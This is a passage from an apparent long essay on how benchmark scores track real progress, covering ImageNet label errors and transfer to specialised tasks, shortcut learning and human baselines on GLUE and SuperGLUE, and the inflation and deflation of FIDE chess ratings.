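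Scores on the new labels are higher and so have less room to rise, which could flatten the slope. But the slope still falls when scores are converted to log-odds. For each unit gained on the original labels, the gain on the new ones was 1.16 between AlexNet and ResNet-152, 0.84 between ResNet-152 and NASNet, and 0.65 between NASNet and Noisy Student. Errors in the new labels may account for some of this decline, since they also limit how high scores can go.

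Part of the reason is that models had learned which of several right answers the old labels would contain. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Someone who recognised all of them and picked one at random would agree with the label "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student agreed 71.1% of the time, and VGG-16, a network from 2014, had already reached 60.0%. But across 253 categories with this kind of ambiguity, only the recent top models did better than choosing at random among the correct answers all the way from the easiest category to the hardest. A model can raise its score without getting better at recognising objects by learning that a certain style of photograph probably came from a search for "desktop computer".

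Beyer and colleagues also scored the original labels against the new ones, as if a model had produced them, and the original labels got 90.0%. BiT-L and Noisy Student, which had accuracies of 87.6% and 88.4% on the original labels, both scored higher than that on the new ones. BiT-L's predictions had been used to help propose the new labels, but Noisy Student's had not. From about this point on, when a top model and the original labels disagreed and only one was right, the model was right more often.

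Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, checked by hand the cases where models scoring around 90% disagreed with the labels. They started from an earlier multi-label version of 20,000 of the pictures, on which their model ViT-3B scored 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five discussed these and decided that 298 (44%) were right answers, unclear cases or faults in the label, which left 378 mistakes and raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%. The model scored 89.5% on the original labels, so most of its apparent errors there were not errors of recognition.

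The panel judged 41% of the remaining mistakes to be "major", meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. For instance, the model labelled a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. On a subset of 1,000 pictures, a second model, Greedy Soups, scored 98.6%, and the best human labeller in an earlier study scored 97.4%. The model's 12-picture lead came from identifying animals and plants. On objects, the human was slightly ahead, with 99.0% against 98.8%.

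These corrections may overstate the models' accuracy, because the panel reviewed only answers that had counted as wrong and so missed cases where a model and the label agreed on the same wrong category. Vasudevan and colleagues also collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. Most older models, back to AlexNet, got between 10 and 25 of them right. CoCa, which reached 91.0% on the original labels in 2022, got 42. Models were therefore still improving at 91%, although the original score could barely show it.

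### Pictures the test did not cover

ImageNet's test pictures have stayed the same since 2012, while the things people photograph and the tasks they give vision models have changed, which is called task-distribution drift. Recht and colleagues avoided newer pictures in their replication because cars and mobile phones no longer looked as they had in the late 2000s. Some of the mismatch was there from the beginning, but it mattered more as people used the trend in ImageNet scores to judge progress in computer vision for medicine, ecology and homes around the world.

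Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* (2019), a test set that breaks the usual link between an object and its setting. Crowd workers photographed household objects against random backgrounds, with random rotations and viewpoints. Models did 40–45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other benchmarks. A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), argued that part of the drop came from models processing whole cluttered scenes and naming other objects in them instead of the intended one.

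The drop is also weak evidence about the trend. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared 98 models and found that a one-point gain on ImageNet went with a 1.46-point gain on ObjectNet. One version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, nearly closed the gap, scoring 76.2% on ImageNet and 72.3% on ObjectNet.

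Progress carried over much less to specialised work. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% and trained each further on six practical tasks. Among models above 70%, one more point on ImageNet went with these changes, with each task's score on a scale from 0 to 100:

- 0.29 points for classifying proteins in microscope images
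- 0.11 for identifying animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras
- 0.05 for detecting melanoma
- 0.02 for recognising diseases of cassava leaves
- 0.01 for grading diabetic eye disease
- 0.00 for classifying land use in satellite images

A flat line could also mean that a task has no room left for improvement, so Fang and colleagues compared some of their results with those of public competitions. On diabetic eye disease, the winning team's agreement with clinicians was 0.936, where 1 is perfect. The researchers' ResNet-50 reached 0.896 with more training data and more varied images, and ResNet-152, which is about two points better on ImageNet, reached 0.890. The task still had room for improvement, but using the better ImageNet model did not raise the score. The slopes are based on few models and weak correlations, so the small differences in slope between tasks mean little.

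An earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues had found consistent gains on 12 other image datasets. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 consisted of images from the web, like ImageNet, so the earlier study had confirmed that progress carried over to similar pictures.

Gains on ImageNet also carried over unevenly across regions. Richards and colleagues tested models on two collections of photos of household objects, taken by people around the world in their homes. On DollarStreet, which covers 54 countries, accuracy rose by 0.53 points for each point gained on ImageNet, compared with 1.18 on ImageNetV2. Models improved almost twice as fast on the photos from Europe as on those from Africa, and the gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

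The tripling needs careful interpretation, because a model that recognises very little anywhere can't have a large gap between regions. Among ResNets, which are far from the weakest models, the average gap was already 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. The other collection, GeoDE, doesn't show the same divergence. Accuracy on it rose by 33.5 points across the range of models, close to the 37.7 on ImageNetV2, and at similar rates in all regions. Richards and colleagues therefore have good evidence that ImageNet overstated progress on DollarStreet's pictures, but not that it did so for home photographs in general.

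### Models of 2026 on the new labels

Volkov and colleagues tested current models on the pictures they had relabelled, excluding pictures with no valid category. EVA-02 is a vision model with further training on ImageNet's own labels. SigLIP 2 learned to match pictures with text from the web. Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 are general-purpose language models that accept images, and GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-6 Astra.

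| Model | Original labels | New labels | Old label wrong, one right category | Tight crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% | 58.0% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% | – |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | 45.9% | 59.7% |

Correcting the labels raises the general-purpose models' scores by more than five points but EVA-02's score hardly at all. EVA-02 still has the highest score on the full set, but it does worse than the other three models on images whose original label was wrong.

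The published figures also set a minimum for how often EVA-02 repeats old errors. Its correct answers on the correctly labelled pictures can account for at most 88.5 percentage points of its original 91.3% score. To score the rest, it must have given the wrong old label on at least a third of the wrongly labelled pictures. For SigLIP 2, the same calculation gives at least 14%. Some of these matches will be pictures where the old label was right and the new one is wrong, or where a lookalike species fooled both the worker and the model. But the difference between the two models is what we would expect if models trained on ImageNet's labels learn the errors in them.

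The last column gives accuracy on 96,051 close-up crops, one for each box the annotators drew. Without the surrounding scene, EVA-02 loses 33 points and falls slightly behind Gemma 4, while SigLIP 2 scores highest. Models trained on whole photographs rarely see such crops, so these scores partly reflect familiarity with the format. Even so, the ranking of the top ImageNet models depends on how much of the scene is in the picture.

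The low scores of the language models also depend on how researchers pose the question. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the original labels of 625 categories. The model scored 70.9% when it described the picture freely and software looked up the closest category, and 76.4% when it received the full list of categories and software mapped any stray answers back to the list. Correcting the labels raised the second score to 82.4% and cut the model's gap to EVA-02 by nearly half, from 13.7 points to 7.7.

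The newer test sets also have wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues counted how often the label differed from the answer when GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same one. This happened for 4.7% of such pictures on ImageNet, using the new labels, and 11.2% on ImageNetV2, from which they estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong. The estimate assumes that the two models are equally reliable on both sets, which may not hold if the newer pictures are harder. If it does hold, wrong labels are another reason that measured accuracy on ImageNetV2 is too low.

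### Where each reading of the line stops holding

The accuracy at which ImageNet stopped working depends on what people wanted the trend to show. Across the whole range that Recht and colleagues tested, up to 83%, higher accuracy was evidence that newer models were better at recognising objects in web photographs. The 68 hard mistakes suggest that this was still broadly true at 91%.

Gains on the original labels began to clearly overstate improvements in object recognition somewhere between 77% and 83% accuracy. Above about 87.5%, the labels were less accurate than the best models, so small differences in score were little evidence of which model recognised objects better.

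The first assumption to fail was that a better ImageNet model would be better at any visual task. For several specialised tasks, it stopped holding at about 70% ImageNet accuracy. AlexNet's successors passed that mark within about two years, long before anyone rebuilt the test set and found a fault in the trend. A replication in 2014 would have shown no problem with the benchmark, but it would not have helped someone choose a model to grade eye scans.

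## How shortcuts lifted scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE

On ImageNet, models gained some points by learning which of several right answers the annotators tended to choose. Language tests had a larger version of this problem, because crowd workers had often written the questions as well as the answers. The best-known case is GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled it from existing English datasets as a set of nine tasks:

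- two on single sentences: whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2)
- three on sentences with similar meanings: pairs from the news (MRPC), pairs of questions from the website Quora (QQP), and pairs to rate for similarity (STS-B)
- four on inference, meaning whether one text follows from or answers another (MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI)

Developers usually took a model pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text and fine-tuned it, training it further on each task's labelled examples. They then uploaded its answers to a website that held the test labels. The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores. WNLI has 146 test items and MNLI has about 20,000, so one WNLI item counts as much as about 137 MNLI items.

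Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured the human baseline for GLUE in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowd workers, who practised each task on 20 items with the answers available and had to get 65% right to continue. Five workers then answered each of 500 test items per task (145 for WNLI), and the majority vote counted as the human answer. Humans scored 87.1 on GLUE, compared with 80.5 for BERT, which Google released in 2018, and 83.9 for the best system on 24 May 2019.

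By early July 2019, the model XLNet had reached 88.4 on GLUE. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced a harder successor with eight tasks, leaving out proposed tasks that BERT could already handle. Its human baseline of 89.8 lasted 20 months. Microsoft's model DeBERTa passed it with 89.9 on 29 December 2020, according to *DeBERTa* (2020), and a combination of several DeBERTa models stood at 90.3 on 6 January 2021.

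### Right answers without the first sentence

In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build MNLI and an older dataset, SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

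In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it had nothing to infer from and should have done no better than always giving the most common answer, which scores about 35%. It scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI.

The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a premise, many wrote a negation such as "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping. To write an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral sentence, they added a detail or a purpose, which made it longer. Some of these habits followed the example in SNLI's instructions, where two dogs running through a field became animals outdoors.

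Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. They scored three leading models of the time on each part of MNLI:

| Model | All items | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

They concluded that the models relied heavily on the clues. The gap between the columns probably exaggerates this reliance, because the hard items were chosen as those where the clues suggest the wrong answer. A model that used only the clues would score close to zero on them, so DIIN must have used the premise to some extent.

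In the table, accuracy rose from DAM to DIIN by 8.3 points on the hard items and 2.3 on the easy ones, and the hard items also gained more in log-odds (0.35 against 0.20). Among these three models, the shortcut therefore mainly inflated the level of the scores rather than the trend, and the improvement from one model to the next did not come only from better use of the clues.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in hypotheses that the models had written.

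### Word overlap in place of inference

A second shortcut does use the premise. In MNLI's training data, if every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the answer is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it, so a model that applies it will be right 89% of the time on such pairs. They built a test called HANS to find out whether models had learned the rule instead of inference. Two of their sentence pairs show how it works:

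| Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer | Answer from word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment | Entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Not entailment | Entailment |

Both premises contain the same words, including every word of the hypothesis, and only the word order shows who paid whom. A model that works out the meaning gets both pairs right, but one that checks only for word overlap gives the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong.

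McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 such pairs from templates for HANS. In half of them, the premise entails the hypothesis. The pairs cover the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause within the premise.

The researchers trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. All four were almost always right when the answer was entailment. When it was not, they scored below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI, failed on every pair in which only the subject and object had swapped places. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and linguists 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and the rest (77%), so they weren't using the overlap rule.

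McCoy and colleagues next added 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS, which suggests that the gap came mostly from the training data rather than a limit of the model. But part of the improvement was superficial. When they left out pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on pairs of that type, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailment".

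In this experiment, a large change in how BERT handled word order came with almost no change in its MNLI score, which moved from 84.1% to 84.4%. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) likewise found that models with similar MNLI scores varied widely on HANS. Both of Messick's threats are present here, because word overlap raises the score without inference and the test contains too few pairs that would expose this.

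### The Winograd schema challenge

WNLI, GLUE's smallest task, comes from a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two that change what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A system receives one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" will be right only half the time.

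Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, presented the test as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), who include two of the test's creators, recall that they had expected a system that solved the schemas to have a reasonable amount of common-sense knowledge, to be able to reason with it, and to be able to act intelligently in general. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed as early as February 2011, when he wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem without addressing the problem of understanding.

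The best of six systems scored 58% on 60 related pronoun problems at the only formal Winograd Schema Challenge competition, held in 2016. In May 2019, Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on 273 schemas with a pretrained language model. Another team reached 90.1% that November.

These methods also determined when systems passed GLUE's human baseline. For a year, systems had done no better on WNLI than always giving the more common answer, which scores 65.1%. Developers then turned the items back into pronoun questions and trained on many similar sentences, which raised the best score to 90.4%. The gain on these 146 items added 2.8 points to XLNet's GLUE average, which was 1.3 points above the human baseline. Without that gain, XLNet would have averaged about 85.6, below the baseline.

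Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 schemas were flawed because a system could solve them with simple associations, such as that people repair roofs and remove fallen trees. But a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these associations explain little of the rise to 90%. Elazar and colleagues, whose work Kocijan and colleagues discuss, attributed the apparent progress to lenient scoring, other leftover clues, and knowledge that leaked in from huge training sets. When they corrected for these, the models' performance dropped significantly.

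Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was natural for humans and easy to score, but not an adequate test of common-sense reasoning. They drew four lessons:

- A stand-in for a larger ability is risky if the gap between the two is wide.
- A machine may solve a task by a different method from the one people use.
- A test should cover as much as possible of the ability in question. Only one of the schemas, for instance, dealt with what people know about other people's beliefs.
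- Tests that are easy to score are often not conclusive.

They also saw little evidence that language models could consistently reason with common sense. That judgement was about the systems of the time and may no longer hold for newer models, but the lessons about the test don't depend on it.

### What the human baselines measured

Scoring "above the human baseline" on GLUE meant doing better than crowd workers who had been given 20 practice items. On QQP, a task of recognising duplicate questions, BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. It reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the workers. Nangia and Bowman themselves could not write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels, so part of BERT's advantage probably came from learning the labels' quirks. QQP alone added 1.2 points to the GLUE average of the best system of May 2019, relative to the human average. When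 Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on no more than 500 examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

They also found that the humans' lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2 on the items where all five workers agreed, and took this as a sign that vague instructions had held the workers back. But choosing items by human agreement favours the humans, so the larger gap is weak evidence. The CoLA scores are better evidence that the human baseline was low, because doctoral students in linguistics had scored 71.3 in an earlier study and the crowd workers scored 66.4.

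SuperGLUE's human baseline was fragile in other ways. The AI Index (2021) pointed out that a system could beat the human average without beating humans on every task, and the combined DeBERTa system was ahead on only three of the eight. Its largest lead was on MultiRC, a reading test, where it scored 76.0 and humans scored 66.9. Without MultiRC, humans have the higher average, 93.1 to 92.3.

MultiRC, where humans lost to the systems, was a poor basis for comparing them. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) found a MultiRC item for which "mass of the object" counts as right and "the object's mass" as wrong. Four annotators supplied the human answers, and nobody published their pay. On other SuperGLUE tasks, pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. For half of the eight tasks, the human score came from 100 test items, while the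 systems answered the full test set. Given these sample sizes, the standard error of the human average is about half a point, as large as DeBERTa's lead.

*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) used a geometric mean instead of the usual arithmetic mean and ranked humans above DeBERTa on SuperGLUE, 88.7 to 87.6. Its printed scores show that the reversal came from including two diagnostic sets that the official score leaves out. On the eight official tasks, DeBERTa leads by either mean.

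Ambiguous items give models a further advantage, much as ambiguous pictures did on ImageNet. Bowman and Dahl (2021) explain in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a person labels an item according to their own reading, while a model can predict the most common label and so beat every individual annotator. They cite a study that found 20% of items across several inference datasets to be significantly ambiguous.

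Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for or against superhuman language ability, since nobody had run a fair comparison. Reporting has not improved much. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmark reports for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Stating the limit matters even more for tests that use human completion times as their measure.

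### Old failures and newer models

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) warned of the opposite mistake, understating what systems can do. In 2017 Jia and Liang had added distracting sentences to passages from SQuAD, a reading test, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. BERT, released a year later, scored 64 on the same altered passages, and a 2019 version of XLNet scored 69. In 2020 a prize-winning paper still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

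Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. This delay matters because newer models can perform very differently. BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's Winograd task, while DeBERTa scored 96%. Anyone who compared the newest systems' successes with the published failures of older ones would have underestimated how credible the successes were.

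Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say which model failed, whether it is well behind the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. The last point matters because a test made up only of one model's errors gives that model a score of zero, however able it is.

HANS results need the same care. Researchers still use BERT to study shortcuts, and *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned BERT got between 1% and 10% of the non-entailment pairs right, depending on the type. This low accuracy makes BERT useful for testing repairs, but the figures don't measure how the models people now use perform.

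Larger models did better on HANS when their prompts included examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% with no examples, 60.0% with one, and 73.2% with several. Small models can still fail. Gemma 3 1B, with about one billion parameters, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), little better than guessing.

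HANS scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, so the evidence about these models is indirect. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested whether 14 models could judge if a conclusion follows from two statements, regardless of whether the conclusion is believable. Six scored above 95%. GPT-6 Astra's results on research mathematics also make it very unlikely that the model confuses who paid whom in a sentence, though this is an inference.

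The older clues may still help newer models on the original datasets. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from the test sentences, which should make most of the inferences impossible. On MNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, kept 72% of its above-chance performance. GPT-4o kept 56% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49%, so they depended less on the remaining clues. On RTE, RoBERTa kept only 19%, less than GPT-4o (48%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (37%). RTE may have had too few training examples for RoBERTa to learn the dataset's clues, or the newer models may have memorised some of the items, which have been public for years.

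### What GLUE's rise did measure

Much of the rise in scores reflected real improvement. When GLUE appeared, models scored about 56% on RTE, close to chance, and by July 2019 the best had reached 86.3%. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, so most of that gain must have come from what models had learned from pretraining or related tasks. GLUE was designed to encourage this kind of transfer.

The claim that models understood language as well as people was premature. GLUE included a separate diagnostic set of sentence pairs that experts wrote to test points such as negation and quantifiers. Classifiers given only the hypothesis did no better than chance on it. In July 2019, when the main score had just passed the human baseline, the best models scored 0.42 on the diagnostic set and humans 0.80. On SuperGLUE's version, which merges two of the three labels, Google's PaLM later scored 72.9 and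 humans 76.6. The two scales differ slightly, but the ability seems to have kept improving and to have approached the human level well after the main score did.

GLUE's trend line is therefore good evidence that pretrained models became much better at learning to reproduce human labels from examples. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how researchers came to treat it as a general marker of progress in language processing, a much broader claim. The difference became obvious with ChatGPT, which could hold a conversation on almost any subject. According to Tedeschi and colleagues, ChatGPT without task-specific training scored 85.2 on RTE and 58.0 on COPA, a test of cause and effect. Specialised models scored about 94 and 99.

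Bowman and Dahl set out four criteria that a sound language benchmark should meet:

- A clearly higher score should be strong evidence of greater skill at the task. This requires the full range of relevant language, and no clues that lead to near-human scores without the skill.
- Labels should be correct, and the scoring should deal properly with items on which careful readers disagree.
- The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference that matters.
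- It should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward models for having them.

MNLI fell short on the first criterion and QQP on the second. The third becomes harder to meet as scores approach the maximum. A few thousand items are enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%, but detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1%, which also removes 5% of the errors, takes about a hundred times as many. On the fourth, SuperGLUE checked for gender bias in how models interpret pronouns but left the result out of the main score.

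Many researchers had responded to GLUE's problems by keeping only the items that current models got wrong. Bowman and Dahl argue that this doesn't meet the first criterion either. Such filtering can remove whole areas of language that the reference model already handles, and a new model can score higher just by making different mistakes from the reference model.

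## What a chess rating measures across decades

GLUE's items stayed the same while models improved, so within about a year the test had little room left to measure further progress. A chess rating doesn't depend on a fixed set of items. It is based on results against opponents, who also improve. Chess ratings have also been in use for more than fifty years, far longer than any AI benchmark has lasted.

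In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen led the world with 2804 points, which ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) describes as his lowest since November 2010. Regan, Macieja and Haworth note in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that the highest rating in 1981 was Anatoly Karpov's 2695. Carlsen's rating is more than 100 points above the one Karpov held as world champion, but whether he also plays better chess depends on whether a point meant the same thing in both years.

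### The Elo formulas

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system, and FIDE, the International Chess Federation, adopted it in 1970. It works in two steps. Before a game between players A and B, their ratings R give A's expected score:

E_A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After the game, A's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual score, S_A, and the expected one:

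new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

The K-factor sets how far one game can move a rating. Since 2014, FIDE has generally set it at 40 for new players and for juniors below 2300, 20 for other players below 2400, and 10 for those above, according to vladchess in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*.

The first formula is the item response formula with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. Its discrimination is ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058 per rating point, for every opponent.

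If a player rated 2000 meets one rated 1600, the 400-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻¹) = 10/11, or about 0.91, and the weaker player about 0.09. With K = 20 for both, the ratings change as follows.

| Result | Player with 2000 | Player with 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player wins | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| Draw | −8.2 | +8.2 |
| Weaker player wins | −18.2 | +18.2 |

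A player who wins ten games and loses one against opponents rated 400 points lower keeps about the same rating. FIDE uses a printed table instead of the formula, so its results differ slightly. For a 400-point gap, the table gives an expected score of 92%.

### A scale without a zero

Like ability in the item response formula, an Elo rating has no natural zero, because only the difference R_B − R_A affects the expected score. FIDE describes the scale as "an arbitrary one" in its regulations. If it added 100 points to every rating, the two players above would have 2100 and 1700, but the stronger player's expected score would still be 0.91 and a win would still bring 1.8 points.

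A player rated 200 points above an opponent on the same list is expected to score 76% against them. The formulas don't apply to gaps between ratings on lists from different years. If every player had improved equally between 1981 and 2026, their games would have ended in the same scores and the ratings would not have moved. The whole list could also drift by 100 points without anyone playing differently.

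Players with long careers partly connect rating lists from different decades, because they played both older and younger generations. But their strength changed as they aged, so they are not a fixed reference point either. To compare playing strength in 1981 and 2026, we need evidence from outside the rating formulas.

### How points enter and leave the pool

Chess ratings inflate when the same strength of play earns a higher rating than before, and deflate when it earns a lower one. Both result from how the rating system accounts for points. When two players have the same K, one gains exactly what the other loses, so their game doesn't change the total number of points. The total changes when players join or leave.

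Suppose a junior enters at 1400, improves until she plays at 1800 strength, and then quits chess. If K was equal in all her games, the 400 points she gained came from her opponents, and they leave the rating pool when she quits. Forty opponents might each be rated 10 points lower without playing any worse, which is deflation. A newcomer who starts at 1800 but plays at 1600 strength causes inflation, since he loses about 200 points to others before his rating settles. Retirement matters because players who compete into old age usually lose points to others as their play declines, while those who stop at their peak do not.

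A higher K for juniors partly offsets the deflation. When a junior with K = 40 beats an adult with K = 20, she gains twice as many points as he loses, and the difference is added to the pool. But juniors mostly play other juniors, as the statistician Sonas (2024) points out in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*. If both have K = 40, their games add no points to the pool, even when both are improving. Chess Scotland has its own system, which gives points to both players when two equally rated juniors draw.

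Sonas, who advised FIDE, blames the deflation mainly on how FIDE calculated first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, 46% of new players started between 1600 and 1899. Those who started between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, which suggests that their first ratings were too low. Those who started above 2000 lost points, so theirs were probably too high. The two errors roughly cancelled out. In the periods he examined after 2015, the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, where newcomers gained the most, and there were too few overrated newcomers to offset those gains.

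FIDE's rating floor, the lowest rating it will publish, fell from 2200 on the first list in 1971 to 1000 by the 2010s. This allowed the pool to grow from about 600 masters to hundreds of thousands of players, many of them children, while the rating's name and formulas stayed the same.

### FIDE's correction of March 2024

Sonas's main evidence for the problem is the gap between expected and actual scores. Over five years of games, players rated 200 points above their opponents scored 68%, while FIDE's table predicted 76%. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against opponents rated near 1400, while the table predicted 8%. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60% as large as differences in rating.

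Some shortfall would appear in any rating system, because a player whose rating is high by luck looks like a bigger favourite than he is, much as a lucky Flickr picture looked clearer than it was in the ImageNet replication. Luck alone does not explain why the shortfall grew steadily over 15 years, though ratings may also have become noisier as more newcomers joined.

On 1 March 2024 FIDE gave every player between 1000 and 2000 a one-time increase, as FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced. *FIDE Set To Make Significant Changes To Rating System In January* (2023) gives the formula and estimates that it would affect 85% of rated players:

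increase = 0.40 × (2000 − old rating)

| Old rating | Increase | New rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 400 | 1400 |
| 1400 | 240 | 1640 |
| 1800 | 80 | 1880 |
| 2000 | 0 | 2000 |

This formula shrinks the gap between any two players rated below 2000 to 60% of its former size, so it changes nearly all predictions, whereas adding 100 points to everyone would have changed none. Players who had 1000 and 1400 points now have 1400 and 1640. With a gap of 240, the weaker player's predicted score is 20%, close to the 19% that Sonas had observed.

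FIDE also tried to stop the deflation from returning. It raised the rating floor to 1400 and now counts two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents when calculating a first rating, which pulls extreme first ratings towards the middle. When Sonas applied the changes to games from 2022 and 2023, they removed about two-thirds of the gap between expected and actual scores. The rest remained because the formula did not change ratings above 2000.

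*FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* reports that FIDE's March 2024 adjustment raised the ratings of about 350,000 players. A player rated 1500 gained 200 points overnight without playing a game, so anyone who plots such a player's rating over time has to treat that month as a break in the line.

It is not yet clear whether the correction worked. Vladchess found that the average rating fell by about one point a month from March 2024 to June 2025 and took this as evidence that deflation was continuing. But about 3,500 new players joined each month, most with low initial ratings. An influx of weak players lowers both the average rating and the rating at a fixed percentile, even if every rating is accurate. Sonas's comparison of expected and actual scores would be a better test.

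Smaller rule changes also affect how many rating points the same results earn. Under the "400-point rule", FIDE treats any rating gap above 400 points as 400, so a favourite's expected score never exceeds 92%. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports that FIDE abolished this for players above 2650 in October 2025, after the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had gained nine points by beating much weaker opponents in open tournaments. Sonas calculated that a grandmaster who scores a typical 12½ out of 13 against players rated some 750 points lower would gain five points if rated 2650 but lose five if rated 2651.

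### Grading the moves

Game results show how players compare with one another, but not whether the whole pool has become stronger. Judging the moves themselves may solve this problem. In 2006, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko graded the world champions with a chess engine (a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves), comparing each move played only with the one the engine rated best. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used a stronger engine, Rybka 3, to evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position, because finding the best move is harder when several others look almost as good.

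For each move i, let δ_i be how much worse it is than the best move. Engines measure this in pawns, and Regan and Haworth shrink the differences when one side is far ahead, because players then care less about them. Their model gives the probability p_i that a player chooses the move:

- y_i = exp(−(δ_i/s)^c)
- p_i = p₀^(1/y_i)

Here p₀ is the probability that the player chooses the best move, and the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1. The parameter s describes how well a player tells good moves from slightly worse ones, with a smaller s meaning greater skill. The parameter c describes how consistently the player avoids poor moves.

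Suppose a level position has only two legal moves, one of them half a pawn worse than the other. Using the values Regan and Haworth fitted for each rating, their model predicts that players rated 2700 choose the better move 83% of the time and players rated 1600 choose it 74% of the time. The difference is modest on a single move, but it adds up over the dozens of moves in a game.

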